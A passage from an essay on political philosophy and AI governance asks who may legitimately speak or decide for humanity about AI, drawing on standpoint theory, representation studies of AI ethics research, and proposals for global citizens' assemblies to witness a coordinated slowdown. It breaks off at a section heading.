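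Táíwò considers these claims fairly innocuous. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that they follow from ordinary empiricism and a plausible account of how society affects what people look for. People learn from experience, their experiences differ, and they tend to investigate what troubles them.

Táíwò's own example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. Residents recruited outside scientists with laboratories and gave sampling kits to their neighbours, and together they proved the agency wrong. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement.

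The residents noticed the problem long before the agency admitted it, but they needed a laboratory to show that the water contained lead, which has no colour or smell. Discrimination by software is often similar. A job applicant sees only their own rejection, and it may take the records of thousands of applicants to show whether the program is biased. Experience is also little help in identifying harms that have not happened to anyone yet. Standpoint theory is therefore a strong reason to include affected people in an investigation, but a weaker reason to treat their account as conclusive.

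### Is the smaller claim easier to meet?

A few hundred people should be easier to represent than eight billion. In 2019, tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn housing complex, organized against their landlord's plan to put facial recognition at the entrance, and the landlord dropped it. Because a tenant who disagreed with the organizers could find them and say so, the constituency was able, in Saward's terms, to reject the organizers' claim to represent it.

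Most of the groups that critics name are harder to consult. Women are half of humanity and the Global South contains most of it, but neither group has a membership list or a meeting at which people could object. Even small research projects have this problem. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges that its "community" consisted of individuals who shared a cultural identity but did not otherwise know each other. They could give their own views but not authorize anyone to speak for the rest.

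Townsend and Lupin describe what may be an easier route to authorization, in which someone becomes a group's spokesperson simply by taking on the role without objection from the group. But the lack of objection means little if the group has never heard of the spokesperson, which is unlikely in one housing complex but almost certain across a continent. Townsend and Lupin also discuss people whom outsiders mistake for a group's spokesperson, sometimes despite their repeated denials. A conference that invites one Kenyan researcher to give "the African view" could easily put the researcher in this position, even if the researcher never claimed to speak for Africa.

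A claim to speak for a particular group is much easier to justify than a claim to speak for humanity if the group's members can find each other and respond to those who speak for them. If the group is large and scattered, the claim is only slightly easier to justify.

### Alcoff on speaking for others

Academics' jobs give them the authority to write about what other people need and want. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) whether this authority is legitimate, especially when those people are unlike the academic or less privileged.

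Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners receive them. If a professor repeats a cleaner's complaint, the audience hears a professor's opinion about cleaners. She adds that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often reinforced the hierarchy they meant to oppose. The professor may get the complaint taken seriously, but people may then consult the professor about cleaners instead of asking the cleaners themselves.

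One response is to speak only for oneself. Alcoff rejects this as a general rule because it can mean abandoning people who cannot speak safely, and because what people say about their own lives also affects how others see their own. She would rather speakers ask why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, who they are accountable to, and what effect their words will probably have. She also wants them to speak with people instead of for them where they can.

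These questions are uncomfortable even for sympathetic researchers. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public participation in AI governance, draws on public testimony by community organizers such as Tawana Petty and the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition. It treats Petty's "documented exhaustion" as evidence of the harm it describes. The paper cites her fully and thanks her, but it relies on public records rather than new interviews, so its academic authors decide what her exhaustion is evidence of.

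Researchers have tried to address part of the problem with positionality statements, in which authors describe their background and how it might affect their work. In 2024 the organizers of FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), a leading AI ethics conference, recommended that authors include one. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, analysed all such statements at the conference since 2018. Some were thoughtful, but others listed identities without explaining how they affected the work, and authors failed to reflect on their ties to industry. Schroeder and colleagues worry that readers will rely on stereotypes to guess what the identities mean for the work. The statements also don't answer Alcoff's question about accountability, because the people a paper describes still can't demand anything from its authors.

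### Táíwò on the people in the room

If outsiders shouldn't speak for a group, the natural alternative is to defer to what its members say. Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but thinks applying it this way often goes wrong. He describes how Helen, a freelance journalist, offered to give him a story about people from a poor, segregated neighbourhood because he is Black and she is not. Táíwò was a university professor who had never lived in such a neighbourhood, and he suspected that if he had, he would never have been on the phone with Helen.

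His parents had entered the United States under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers. Their advantages helped him into advanced classes at school and then into university. The same advantages that separated him from the people in Helen's story also put him in a position to receive offers on their behalf. He points out that the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day vastly outnumber the roughly 112,000 Nigerian Americans with advanced degrees.

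When people in influential places defer to whichever members of a group are present, they tend to strengthen what Táíwò calls *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He grants that deference is often better than what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But deference directs attention to how people in the room treat each other and away from how they got in. He prefers the approach of Flint residents, who set up a new collaboration with scientists and used it to get the lead out of their water.

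An unusual background does not by itself disqualify a representative. Members of parliament are also better educated than most of their voters, but those voters can replace them. Nobody elected Táíwò to speak for poor Black Americans, so they could not have dismissed him if he had accepted Helen's offer and got the story wrong. His argument seems to deserve particular attention in AI ethics, where taking part in the discussion usually requires a research degree, fluent English and often a visa.

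### Where authors and study participants come from

In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined the people studied in FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Of the 128 papers with human participants whose countries they could identify, 84 percent used only participants from Western countries and 63 percent used only Americans. "Participants" here includes people whose existing data was reused, since 70 percent of the papers relied entirely on existing datasets. Thirteen papers used the same credit data on 1,000 people in Germany, and probably few of those people knew.

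Those figures are now out of date. In July 2026, Shrestha and colleagues, a team based largely in Nepal, released a newer count, which covers 692 papers on AI bias from FAccT and elsewhere, published between 2015 and early 2026. The table compares the number of papers by first authors in four countries with each country's approximate share of the world's population.

| Country | Papers by first authors there | Share of papers | Share of humanity |
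|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 337 | 48.7% | 4% |
| China | 51 | 7.4% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 6.8% | 1% |
| India | 20 | 2.9% | 17% |

The American share rises to 58 percent in general fairness research, which produces definitions and tests that specialists in medicine and other fields then adopt. Shrestha and colleagues worry that these definitions and tests may not suit everyone. Direct eye contact often signals confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan, so a hiring program that rewarded it might be unfair to applicants in Osaka even if it looked fair in Boston.

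The new count covers authors, so it can't show whether the participants have become less Western since 2022. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that papers mostly discussed countries in the Global North, although its search method may have missed some work on the South. All this counts heavily against a claim to speak for people harmed by AI worldwide, but much less against Americans who study how American courts treat Black defendants.

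*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports an online poll in which participants broadly recognized the conference's American and Western tilt. Seventy-one percent wanted local meetups for people who can't get a visa, and nobody voted against the idea. However, the 128 voters were self-selected, and their number equalled only 6.5 percent of the membership of the conference's main Slack channel, about the same as the turnout for Frankfurt's council of foreign residents.

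### How papers treat the people they discuss

Birhane and colleagues read 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and AIES, the other main AI ethics conference. Forty percent mentioned no impact of AI on particular people or groups, and another 31 percent mentioned unequal impact only in passing. Of the papers that made unequal harm their main subject, 89 percent named the groups concerned, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those that mentioned it only in passing.

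Researchers can also name a group without consulting it. Birhane and colleagues criticise papers that proposed ways to make COMPAS scores fairer but did not examine whether better scores would help the people being rated. They contrast these with a project in which researchers, community organizers and people who had experienced marginalization worked together to design a toolkit for auditing AI.

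The field was already improving. The share of papers that ignored the issue fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2021, while the share that engaged with it substantially rose from 12 to 37 percent. The trend may have continued in papers published since the count, which make up most of the literature. The two conferences had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

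*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI. Researchers usually decided whom to recruit, and most projects were in the Global North. Participants mostly joined while a team was building a dataset or monitoring a system already in use, which is late to be asking whether to build the system at all. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for their variety, so the pattern may not hold for the whole field.

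### Who pays for the work

FAccT takes money from companies and foundations. Its *Sponsorship Policy* says that this money helps people afford to attend, but that it also raises concerns about the conference's independence. Access and independence conflict because the money that could bring in more people from poor countries may come from companies whose products they want to criticise. In the 2025 poll, 72 percent rejected a proposal to cut reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees. Participants could not agree on how much corporate money was acceptable.

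Some members had complained years earlier. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) called for stronger rules on conflicts of interest and more room for activists who could speak directly about harm. One respondent in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

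*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It found, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts, that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point received money from Big Tech or worked there. The count is old, and its definition is broad enough to include a professor who received one small grant long ago. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry now funds more AI papers and that these increasingly cite one another, but it covers AI research in general. In research on bias, Shrestha and colleagues found that Google had the largest share of authorships in general fairness among the leading institutions, while Carnegie Mellon and Cornell more often supplied the first author.

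Ethics critics can avoid company money by taking foundation grants. In 2021 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Such grants reduce the conflict of interest, but they don't make the researchers accountable to the people they speak for, a problem safety advocates also face. People harmed by a welfare algorithm, for example, can't withdraw a foundation's grant if the researchers misrepresent them.

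### Groups that affected people run

The critics' best reply is that some organizations belong to the people they speak for. Dudy and colleagues describe how Queer in AI, a group of queer researchers, has persuaded major conferences to revise their registration forms, protect participants' privacy and make it easier for authors to change their names. Kim and colleagues cite the group as a case where researchers and participants are not clearly distinct. In 2021 the group stopped taking Google's money in protest at the treatment of Gebru and others. Its members are already "in the room", in Táíwò's sense, but the group has good grounds to speak about queer people in AI research.

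Unions can give their members firmer control over who speaks for them. The Writers Guild of America represents film and television writers, who elect its leaders and can vote them out or reject the contracts they negotiate. In 2023 almost 98 percent of those voting authorized a strike, and AI became one of its central issues. The strike lasted 148 days and ended after the union's negotiators reached a deal. Under it, studios can't force writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they're given is AI-generated. Members then approved the contract with 99 percent of the vote. The Guild has a real mandate on AI, but only from several thousand American writers, and it bargains for their jobs and pay.

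Workers in poorer countries have begun to organize too. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. They are in a weaker position than Hollywood writers because many work for contractors, which a technology company can replace.

Critics can also reply that they seldom ask to decide for anyone. Müller and Spielkamp want parliaments, workplaces and communities to decide the future of AI, and Wang calls for a more participatory process and stronger employment laws. Nobody needs a mandate to make such proposals. But critics have some influence that nobody voted on, because developers elsewhere adopt their definitions and tests of fairness. Shrestha and colleagues report that language models can show biases in Nepal that tests developed in other countries may miss. A Nepali hospital that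 relied on such a test would be accepting a standard its patients had no part in choosing.

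## The view that nobody has a mandate and one must be created

Some people conclude that none of these actors has the right to decide about AI for humanity, and that someone should therefore create a body that does. One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that "no small group deserves the power" to direct such a technology, and applies this to well-meaning executives, nation-states and AI systems.

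It is hard to dispute that nobody has a mandate from humanity, since even an elected president has one from only a small part of it. The claim that one must be created needs a further argument, because some decisions, such as those about music or shoes, don't require a mandate from humanity. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give an argument for one decision, how fast to develop frontier AI. They think that no company or country can safely slow down alone, so any slowdown has to be joint.

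### The stag hunt

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Landemore and Tang published their proposal eleven days later, and argued that this agreement would not end the race. They see a race among American laboratories inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules, so ending the race with China would deprive the companies of their best excuse.

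They compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others. The stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing on.

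Some invented numbers show how the trap works. The table gives the payoff to one laboratory, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

A laboratory does better by slowing down if it expects its rival to slow down (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (2 rather than 0). If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A laboratory that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival slowing down will therefore race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Better information about the rival could be enough to change its decision.

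But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance doesn't solve. Landemore and Tang think the situation is a stag hunt because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or expects the lead to be permanent, will see a prisoner's dilemma. Some American officials seem to see one. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely", and reports that Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. The stag-hunt argument therefore probably holds for only some of the players.

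### Why the witness should be independent

Landemore and Tang say that the players need verification and a witness they all believe before they can trust each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a start on verification by promising outside evaluators employee-level access. However, the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has even less. The American and Chinese governments can't be the witness either, because they are in the race. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

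Randomly chosen citizens can't inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on technical evaluators, whose access the companies or their governments could withdraw. An assembly of these citizens could question the evaluators in public and report whether each side was keeping its promises. The Chinese government might find that report harder to dismiss than one from the US government, but it would still have to let inspectors in, which it has so far been unwilling to do.

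Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, compares AI with the hole in the ozone layer. Investors forced managers to switch refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol set a date for ending the old ones. This is a good argument for shared rules over voluntary pledges, but governments wrote the protocol, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so it is a better precedent for a treaty than for an assembly.

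### How selection by lot works

Organizers usually choose a citizens' assembly in four steps. The figures here come from Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020.

1. **Invitation.** The organizers draw random addresses and write to them. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households.
2. **Acceptance.** Some of the people who receive the letter volunteer. About 1,750 did, which is roughly 6 percent of the households.
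3. **Stratification.** The organizers sort the volunteers by characteristics such as age, gender, education and region, and set quotas that match the population.
4. **Second lottery.** A computer draws members at random within those quotas. In this case it drew 110.

The second step is the weak one, because people who volunteer differ from people who don't. Suppose the organizers invite 10,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI. If 6 percent of the worried people and 2 percent of the others accept, the pool contains 300 worried people and 100 others, so it is three-quarters worried even though the public was evenly divided.

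Quotas for age and gender won't correct this, since the worried people probably outnumber the others in every age group. A quota for attitudes to AI would correct it, and Climate Assembly UK had a similar quota for attitudes to climate change. But organizers can only set such a quota if they already know what the public thinks, and finding that out for the whole world would take a very large survey. They also can't set quotas for everything that makes people decline to take part, such as distrust of institutions or a second job.

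Supporters of proportional representation once similarly argued that a representative body should resemble the public. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* traces their favourite metaphor to a 1789 speech by Mirabeau, who said a representative body should be to the nation what a scale map is to its land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* instead calls small assemblies "lossy representations" of the public, a computing term for copies that leave out some of the original.

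### Who would sit in a world assembly

In a 1,000-member assembly for 8.2 billion people, each seat would stand for 8.2 million. A country's number of seats is its population divided by that figure:

| Country | Population | Population ÷ 8.2 million | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 176.8 | 177 |
| China | 1.42 billion | 173.2 | 173 |
| United States | 343 million | 41.8 | 42 |
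| Nigeria | 233 million | 28.4 | 28 |

India would have more than four times as many assembly members as the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Uruguay, with about 3.4 million people, would be entitled to 0.4 of a seat. If the organizers drew people at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the assembly included any Uruguayans. Uruguay's government has a seat at the United Nations, so an assembly like this would suit small countries better as an addition to the UN than as a replacement.

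If V-Dem is right that 74 percent of people live in autocracies, about 740 of the members would come from them. Some might not dare to contradict their governments, particularly on a question as sensitive as the race between China and the United States. Organizers could help by letting them vote secretly and speak anonymously, but a government could still influence its citizens before the first meeting.

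An assembly of this size could give a fair picture of humanity but a poor one of most countries. If its members were a true random sample, the share voting yes on a question would usually fall within about 3 percentage points of the share worldwide. For Nigeria, which has 28 members, the margin would be about 19 points.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which brought together 100 people online in 2021. There is no world register of addresses, so the organizers used NASA's population data to draw 100 points around the world, weighted toward more populated areas (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). A community organization at each point then recruited candidates by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, so nobody needed a phone or a formal address.

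According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, hosts were supposed to find four to six candidates each, and the final pool had 675. A second lottery picked 100 of them to match the world's population by gender, age, geography, education and attitude to climate change. e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* gives the planned membership, which included 60 people from Asia, 17 from Africa and 70 who earned $10 a day or less. Few international meetings have a similar mix of members, but the hosts' role was a weakness because they had to judge for themselves which candidates reflected their community's diversity.

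The members spent 68 hours on the question of how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". A local host helped each member as needed with transport, translation, internet access and payment. Funders included the Scottish Government and the European Climate Foundation, according to WordDisk's *Global Assembly*. A 1,000-member assembly would need about ten times as much of this help, and its organizers would have to raise the money without taking any from AI companies or from governments competing to develop AI.

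The Global Assembly had little effect on decisions. Bürgerrat's *Global assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that participants, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, read out a declaration on November 1 at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Governments were free to ignore the declaration, which called for drastic cuts in emissions and for limiting warming to 1.5°C, a goal they had already endorsed in the Paris Agreement. Curato and Chalaye, in *Evaluation of the Global Assembly*, point to the need for stronger links with policymaking.

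The full evaluation, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues' *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), is not entirely independent. Its lead author, Nicole Curato, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and Participedia lists her research centre at the University of Canberra among the founding partners. It still openly describes the assembly's problems. Some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate. Discussions depended on English as the common language, and some people took part from war zones or high-crime areas. The proceedings contained few serious challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability.

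In the foreword, the political theorist John Dryzek asks readers to compare the Global Assembly with the real alternatives instead of an ideal. He describes the UN's public consultations on its 2015 development goals as haphazard and mostly inconsequential, and says NGOs from rich countries dominate global civil society. Compared with these alternatives, the assembly did well, and it showed that people with very different lives and languages can work through a complicated subject together.

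No comparable world assembly on AI has met yet, but several groups are doing preparatory work. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several possible designs for one, including local discussions that follow a common framework and feed into a global report. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, and in September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. In South Korea, a member of the presidential council on AI strategy has run a citizens' assembly, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* workshop report.

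### Should the companies host it?

A month before the proposal with Tang, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan that relied on the companies she would later want to keep at a distance. Her reason was speed. A full round of assemblies takes years, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, and could ask them within a single week what they want from AI and what it should never do. The plan has three tiers:

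1. AI models consult the public and draft a short statement of principles within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People deliberate with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace the first draft.
3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the result.

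The first tier is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. It is less clear that companies are willing to do it. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 program for collecting public input, which funded ten teams, and says the program fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Landemore also acknowledges that users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models would not summarize their answers neutrally. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other to leave a record of their disagreements, though she accepts that a few laboratories would still control them all. An AI company that summarizes what humanity thinks about AI companies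 has a conflict of interest, however many models it uses.

She replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But the correction often took more than a century, and the people left out had to fight for it. Her better safeguard is the third tier, a global assembly that could overrule the first draft. The UN would convene it to keep the companies from controlling the process. The danger is that the companies will pay for the cheap first tier and the third will go unfunded.

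The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) rejects corporate hosting. It argues that civil society should host instead, excluding universities that take the industry's money, because a founder who depends on powerful companies can't write rules to restrain them. Landemore's two essays are easier to reconcile than they look, because a company can reasonably help collect opinions about what AI is for but can't be a neutral witness to whether it has kept its own promise to slow down.

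Austin's minimum requirements for AI governance are that it be representative, transparent and accountable. The two proposals compare as follows:

| Requirement | Independent world assembly | Consultation hosted by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | By design, if enough different people accept | Leaves out most of humanity at first, since it starts with users |
| Transparent | Can publish its evidence, votes and reasons | Depends on how much the companies reveal about their models |
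| Accountable | The public cannot remove members, who go home afterwards | Companies answer mainly to shareholders and can ignore the results |

Neither does well on accountability. An assembly's main protection against abuse is that its members hold no lasting power and have no political career to protect. This makes abuse less likely, but it also leaves the public no way to punish it.

### What it should decide

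*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are good at judging values and acceptable risk but should not investigate technical incidents. Incidents need a quick answer from specialists, and giving an assembly the details could spread dangerous information.

How fast frontier AI should advance is partly a question of values and partly a technical one. Ordinary people can judge how much risk to accept, but they first need an estimate of that risk, so whoever chooses the experts has a lot of influence. In 2021 a nine-person committee chose them. Safety advocates, company scientists and ethics critics would each pick very different people for such a committee on AI, and an assembly that heard from only one of these groups would probably reach that group's conclusion. Letting assembly members call their own witnesses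 would partly remedy this.

Some people worry that a world assembly could come too early. Another post on the forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, asks readers to imagine that a world assembly in the early 1970s had put air pollution first and left climate change for later. Governments might have cited that verdict for decades. The writer also expects that most countries' assemblies would not discuss AI safety unless someone raised it. An assembly that met every few years would reduce the risk of an early mistake but cost more.

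### Who authorizes the organizers?

A new body can't get its first mandate from a procedure it hasn't created yet. Ten unelected people from the founding organizations ran the strategy of the 2021 assembly. They decided the question, who would advise the members and how the lottery would work. They were self-appointed, like the campaigners the new body is supposed to improve on.

Landemore proposes that the UN convene the global assembly. That would give the organizers authority delegated by governments, but most of these governments are autocracies, and the United States already regards a UN panel that only publishes reports as overreach. Civil society organizers would be more independent of states but would rely on donors. Proponents can reasonably reply that every democratic institution began without a democratic mandate, since no electorate voted on whether to hold the first election.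 The assembly's mandate would then depend on whether people accept it once they can see it at work and are free to reject it. Referendums on its proposals would test this most clearly, which is presumably why Landemore wants them, though only where possible.

### People who were not drawn

In a 1,000-member assembly, a person's chance of selection is about one in 8.2 million. People who aren't selected get no vote and can't replace a member who does badly. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry calls the 2021 assembly's interim statement the first with "any claim to democratically represent the voice of humanity". The glossary in the evaluation says that the members "represented only themselves" but together approximated a sample of the world's population. The glossary is more accurate, because the members' resemblance to the world's population makes their views good evidence of what people might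 think but doesn't authorize them to speak for those people.

Defenders of sortition (selection by lot) reply that it treats everyone equally. A cleaner in Lagos has the same chance of being chosen as a billionaire in San Francisco, but not the same chance of winning office or getting a meeting with a senator. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that ordinary people who deliberate under good conditions can find common ground that a large majority of them supports.

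Deliberation limits what an assembly can claim, because it changes the members. After weeks of expert evidence, they know more than the public they came from and may no longer agree with it. Proponents consider this an advantage, because the result shows what people would think if they had time to learn. But an assembly that supports a slowdown can say only that a fair sample of humanity came to want one after studying the subject, not that humanity wants one. That is still a stronger claim than any campaign group or company can make.

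### Can a thousand people bind a state?

A citizens' assembly has no army, courts or budget, so it can't bind a state that refuses to cooperate. Even a friendly government can reject its proposals. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them, and others were weakened. In Ireland, by contrast, the government held a referendum in 2018 on abortion, on which a citizens' assembly had recommended reform, and voters approved the change by about two to one. The referendum gave the change its authority, and the assembly had helped to show that the country was ready to consider it.

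Landemore accepts that a global AI constitution would not be enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and NGOs invoke against those who violate it. States that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips. But the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration, so it had government support from the start. It also gained influence over decades, while Landemore and Tang want to slow a race that the companies say may reach its most dangerous stage within a few years. The United States has most of the world's computing power, so a group of states that excluded it would have little access to chips to withhold.

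The September proposal partly avoids this objection because a witness doesn't need to command anyone. A credible report that the others are keeping their promises is enough if the race really is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, the slowdown will need rules that states enforce.

A company could also give an assembly real power over itself. In 2024, Democracy Without Borders published a proposal for a global citizens' assembly to replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or join them. Such an assembly could, at least in theory, stop a training run, though only at OpenAI. Governments could make a more modest commitment to answer an assembly's recommendations in public and explain any they reject. The Citizens' Track has already sent the UN practical suggestions for including citizens in its next Dialogue.

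## Whether unequal use of the objection weakens it

A safety advocate who hears "nobody elected you" can answer that nobody elected the critic either. As a retort this is a little childish, but there is a serious argument behind it:

1. Humanity has not authorized any safety advocate to speak or decide for it.
2. A lack of authorization disqualifies people from speaking or deciding for humanity.
3. Humanity has not authorized any company, government or ethics critic either.
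4. So either the lack disqualifies all of them, or it disqualifies nobody.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic who wants to disqualify only the advocates has to reject one of the premises. Hardly anyone rejects step 1, though advocates come close when they present a poll of Americans as the view of all humanity.

Governments reject step 3, or at least its relevance. Their citizens authorized them, and they can say that a country needs nobody else's permission to make rules for its own territory. Companies reject step 2 because selling a legal product isn't a claim to represent anyone. Safety advocates also reject it, because they think a warning needs no mandate. Ethics critics can say that the argument doesn't concern them, since they speak for particular groups. Landemore and Tang can accept every step and conclude that none of these actors should decide, which is why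 they want an assembly.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating speaking and deciding as the same thing. If step 2 covers only decisions, the conclusion is that anyone may speak about humanity's future, but no actor on the list may decide it for everybody. Most sides could accept this, though each would get less than it wants. Acting on their own authority, advocates could issue warnings but not impose a worldwide ban, and a group of companies could not set binding standards for the world.

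### What a double standard proves

Suppose a lobbyist for AI companies tells a Senate committee to ignore Pause AI because nobody elected it. A senator could ask who elected the lobbyist. If the lobbyist answers that the member companies freely joined their association, the senator can point out that Pause AI's supporters chose to join it too. The lobbyist then has to drop the objection, accept that it also applies to the companies, or explain why it applies only to Pause AI.

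*Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, examines replies like the senator's. People can answer a condemnation by challenging the critic's right to make it, without denying or defending what they did. The critic may have done something similar, which invites the retort "look who's talking", or may share responsibility for the thing they condemn, which invites "you're involved in it yourself". The lobbyist faces the first retort. A government that opposed every international body on AI and then complained that campaigners had no international mandate would face the second, because it had helped to prevent anyone from getting one.

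Neither retort makes the charge false. If police stop only red cars for speeding, the driver of a red car can fairly complain about the police but was still speeding. Similarly, Pause AI has no mandate from humanity, no matter who points this out or why.

Philosophers disagree about how much a critic's hypocrisy matters. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites violate equality by treating their own interests as better protected from blame than other people's. Macalester Bell replied in 2013, in *The Standing to Blame*, that a hypocrite's blame can still be accurate and prompt someone to improve. The dispute seems less important for AI policy than for private life, since lawmakers mainly need to know whether a complaint is true.

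A lobbyist who argues that unelected people shouldn't influence policy, but would never accept that as a reason to exclude lobbyists, probably doesn't believe it. The committee would still have to judge the rule on its merits, but it shouldn't count the lobbyist among the rule's supporters.

The charge of selective use matters most when people have to choose between rivals. If the committee has room for one more witness, and neither the lobbyist nor the campaigner has a mandate, the lack of one can't be a reason to prefer the lobbyist. The senators should choose on other grounds, such as what each witness knows and whether anyone else will make the same case. The charge matters much less when only one actor is asking for power. If Pause AI demanded a veto over training runs, its lack of a mandate would be a good reason to refuse, even if the only person who raised the objection applied it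 selectively.

### Gifts and mansions

Philanthropists face much the same objection. Scott Alexander, who later denied that AI safety was a corporate plot, defended them in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019) against critics who call large donations undemocratic. One of his arguments was that people raise the objection selectively. He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had attracted far more criticism for giving $100 million to help poor students than for buying a $59 million mansion. If people mainly worried that billionaires had too much, the mansion should have drawn more criticism.

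Alexander also applied the test to the critics' preferred alternative, letting elected representatives control the money. Congress had a 19 percent approval rating at the time and Bill Gates had a 76 percent rating, so Alexander asked why it was democratic to move money from people the public likes to people it hates. He added that if voters use the democratic process to produce laws and taxes that favour private giving, the system is already carrying out their will.

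The best reply to the point about the mansion comes from the political theorist Rob Reich, who argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large donors exercise power over public matters, with tax breaks and very little accountability. A mansion doesn't affect other people's children, but Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to the schools of Newark, New Jersey, came with plans to change how the city ran them. Politicians and donors had settled much of the plan before most residents heard about it. Critics who objected to the gift and ignored the mansion could therefore explain the difference, because their complaint was about who governs the schools.

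The comparison with Congress is also weaker than it seems. Even if Congress represents people badly, that gives Gates no authority over them, and voters can dismiss their representatives but not him. The argument is stronger abroad, because a family in Malawi that gets mosquito nets from an American foundation can't vote for Congress either, so handing the foundation's money to Congress would give the family no more control over it. The laws that favour giving do so for almost every cause, so they don't show that voters endorsed any one donor's plans.

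Critics of safety donors can use Reich's reply. It is not hypocritical to question a grant that places a fellow in a senator's office while ignoring the donor's yacht, because only the grant affects public policy. But this reply does not excuse critics who ignore Leading the Future, because the AI executives and investors behind it also spend money to influence Congress. A charge of selective use is strongest when the cases are alike in the respect the critic says is important.

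### Eight critics and their own side

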